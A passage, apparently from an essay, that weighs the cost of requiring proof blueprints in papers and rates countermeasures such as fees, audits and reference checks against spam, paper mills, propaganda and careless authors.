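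That effort is worthwhile if enough people rely on the paper. Suppose a blueprint takes an author six hours and saves each person who checks the paper one hour. If only four reviewers check it, the total work rises by two hours. If 30 later readers also check it, the total falls by 28 hours. A careless author could have a model write the blueprint in a minute, so requiring one would not make writing a paper as much work as it used to be. But a false link in a blueprint should take less time to find than the same mistake in twenty pages of prose.

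These measures suit different problems, and none works well against all four in this table. The ratings are rough judgments from the evidence above:

| Measure | Spam | Paper mills | Propaganda | Honest carelessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | Strong, if senders can't avoid it | Weak, since each sale earns far more | Weak, since a sponsor can pay | Weak, since checking earns no discount |
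| Limit per sender | Moderate, if new accounts are hard to open | Weak, since each customer can submit | Weak, since operators use many accounts | Moderate, since people may choose their best work |
| Endorsement or identity check | Moderate | Weak, since mills can pay for it | Moderate, but risky for anonymous speakers | Weak, since most authors can pass it |
| Audits with penalties | Weak, since accounts are disposable | Moderate, if customers lose their jobs or credit | Weak, since operators are often out of reach | Strong, if audits are frequent |
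| Cutting off payments | Strong | Strong, if employers stop counting papers | Weak, when a state pays | Little effect |
| Monitoring by model providers | Weak | Weak | Weak, given open-weight models | Little effect |
| Automatic reference checks | Little effect | Weak, since mills can cite real works | Little effect | Strong for invented references only |
| Shared data, code and blueprints | Little effect | Moderate, since consistent fakes take more work | Little effect | Moderate |
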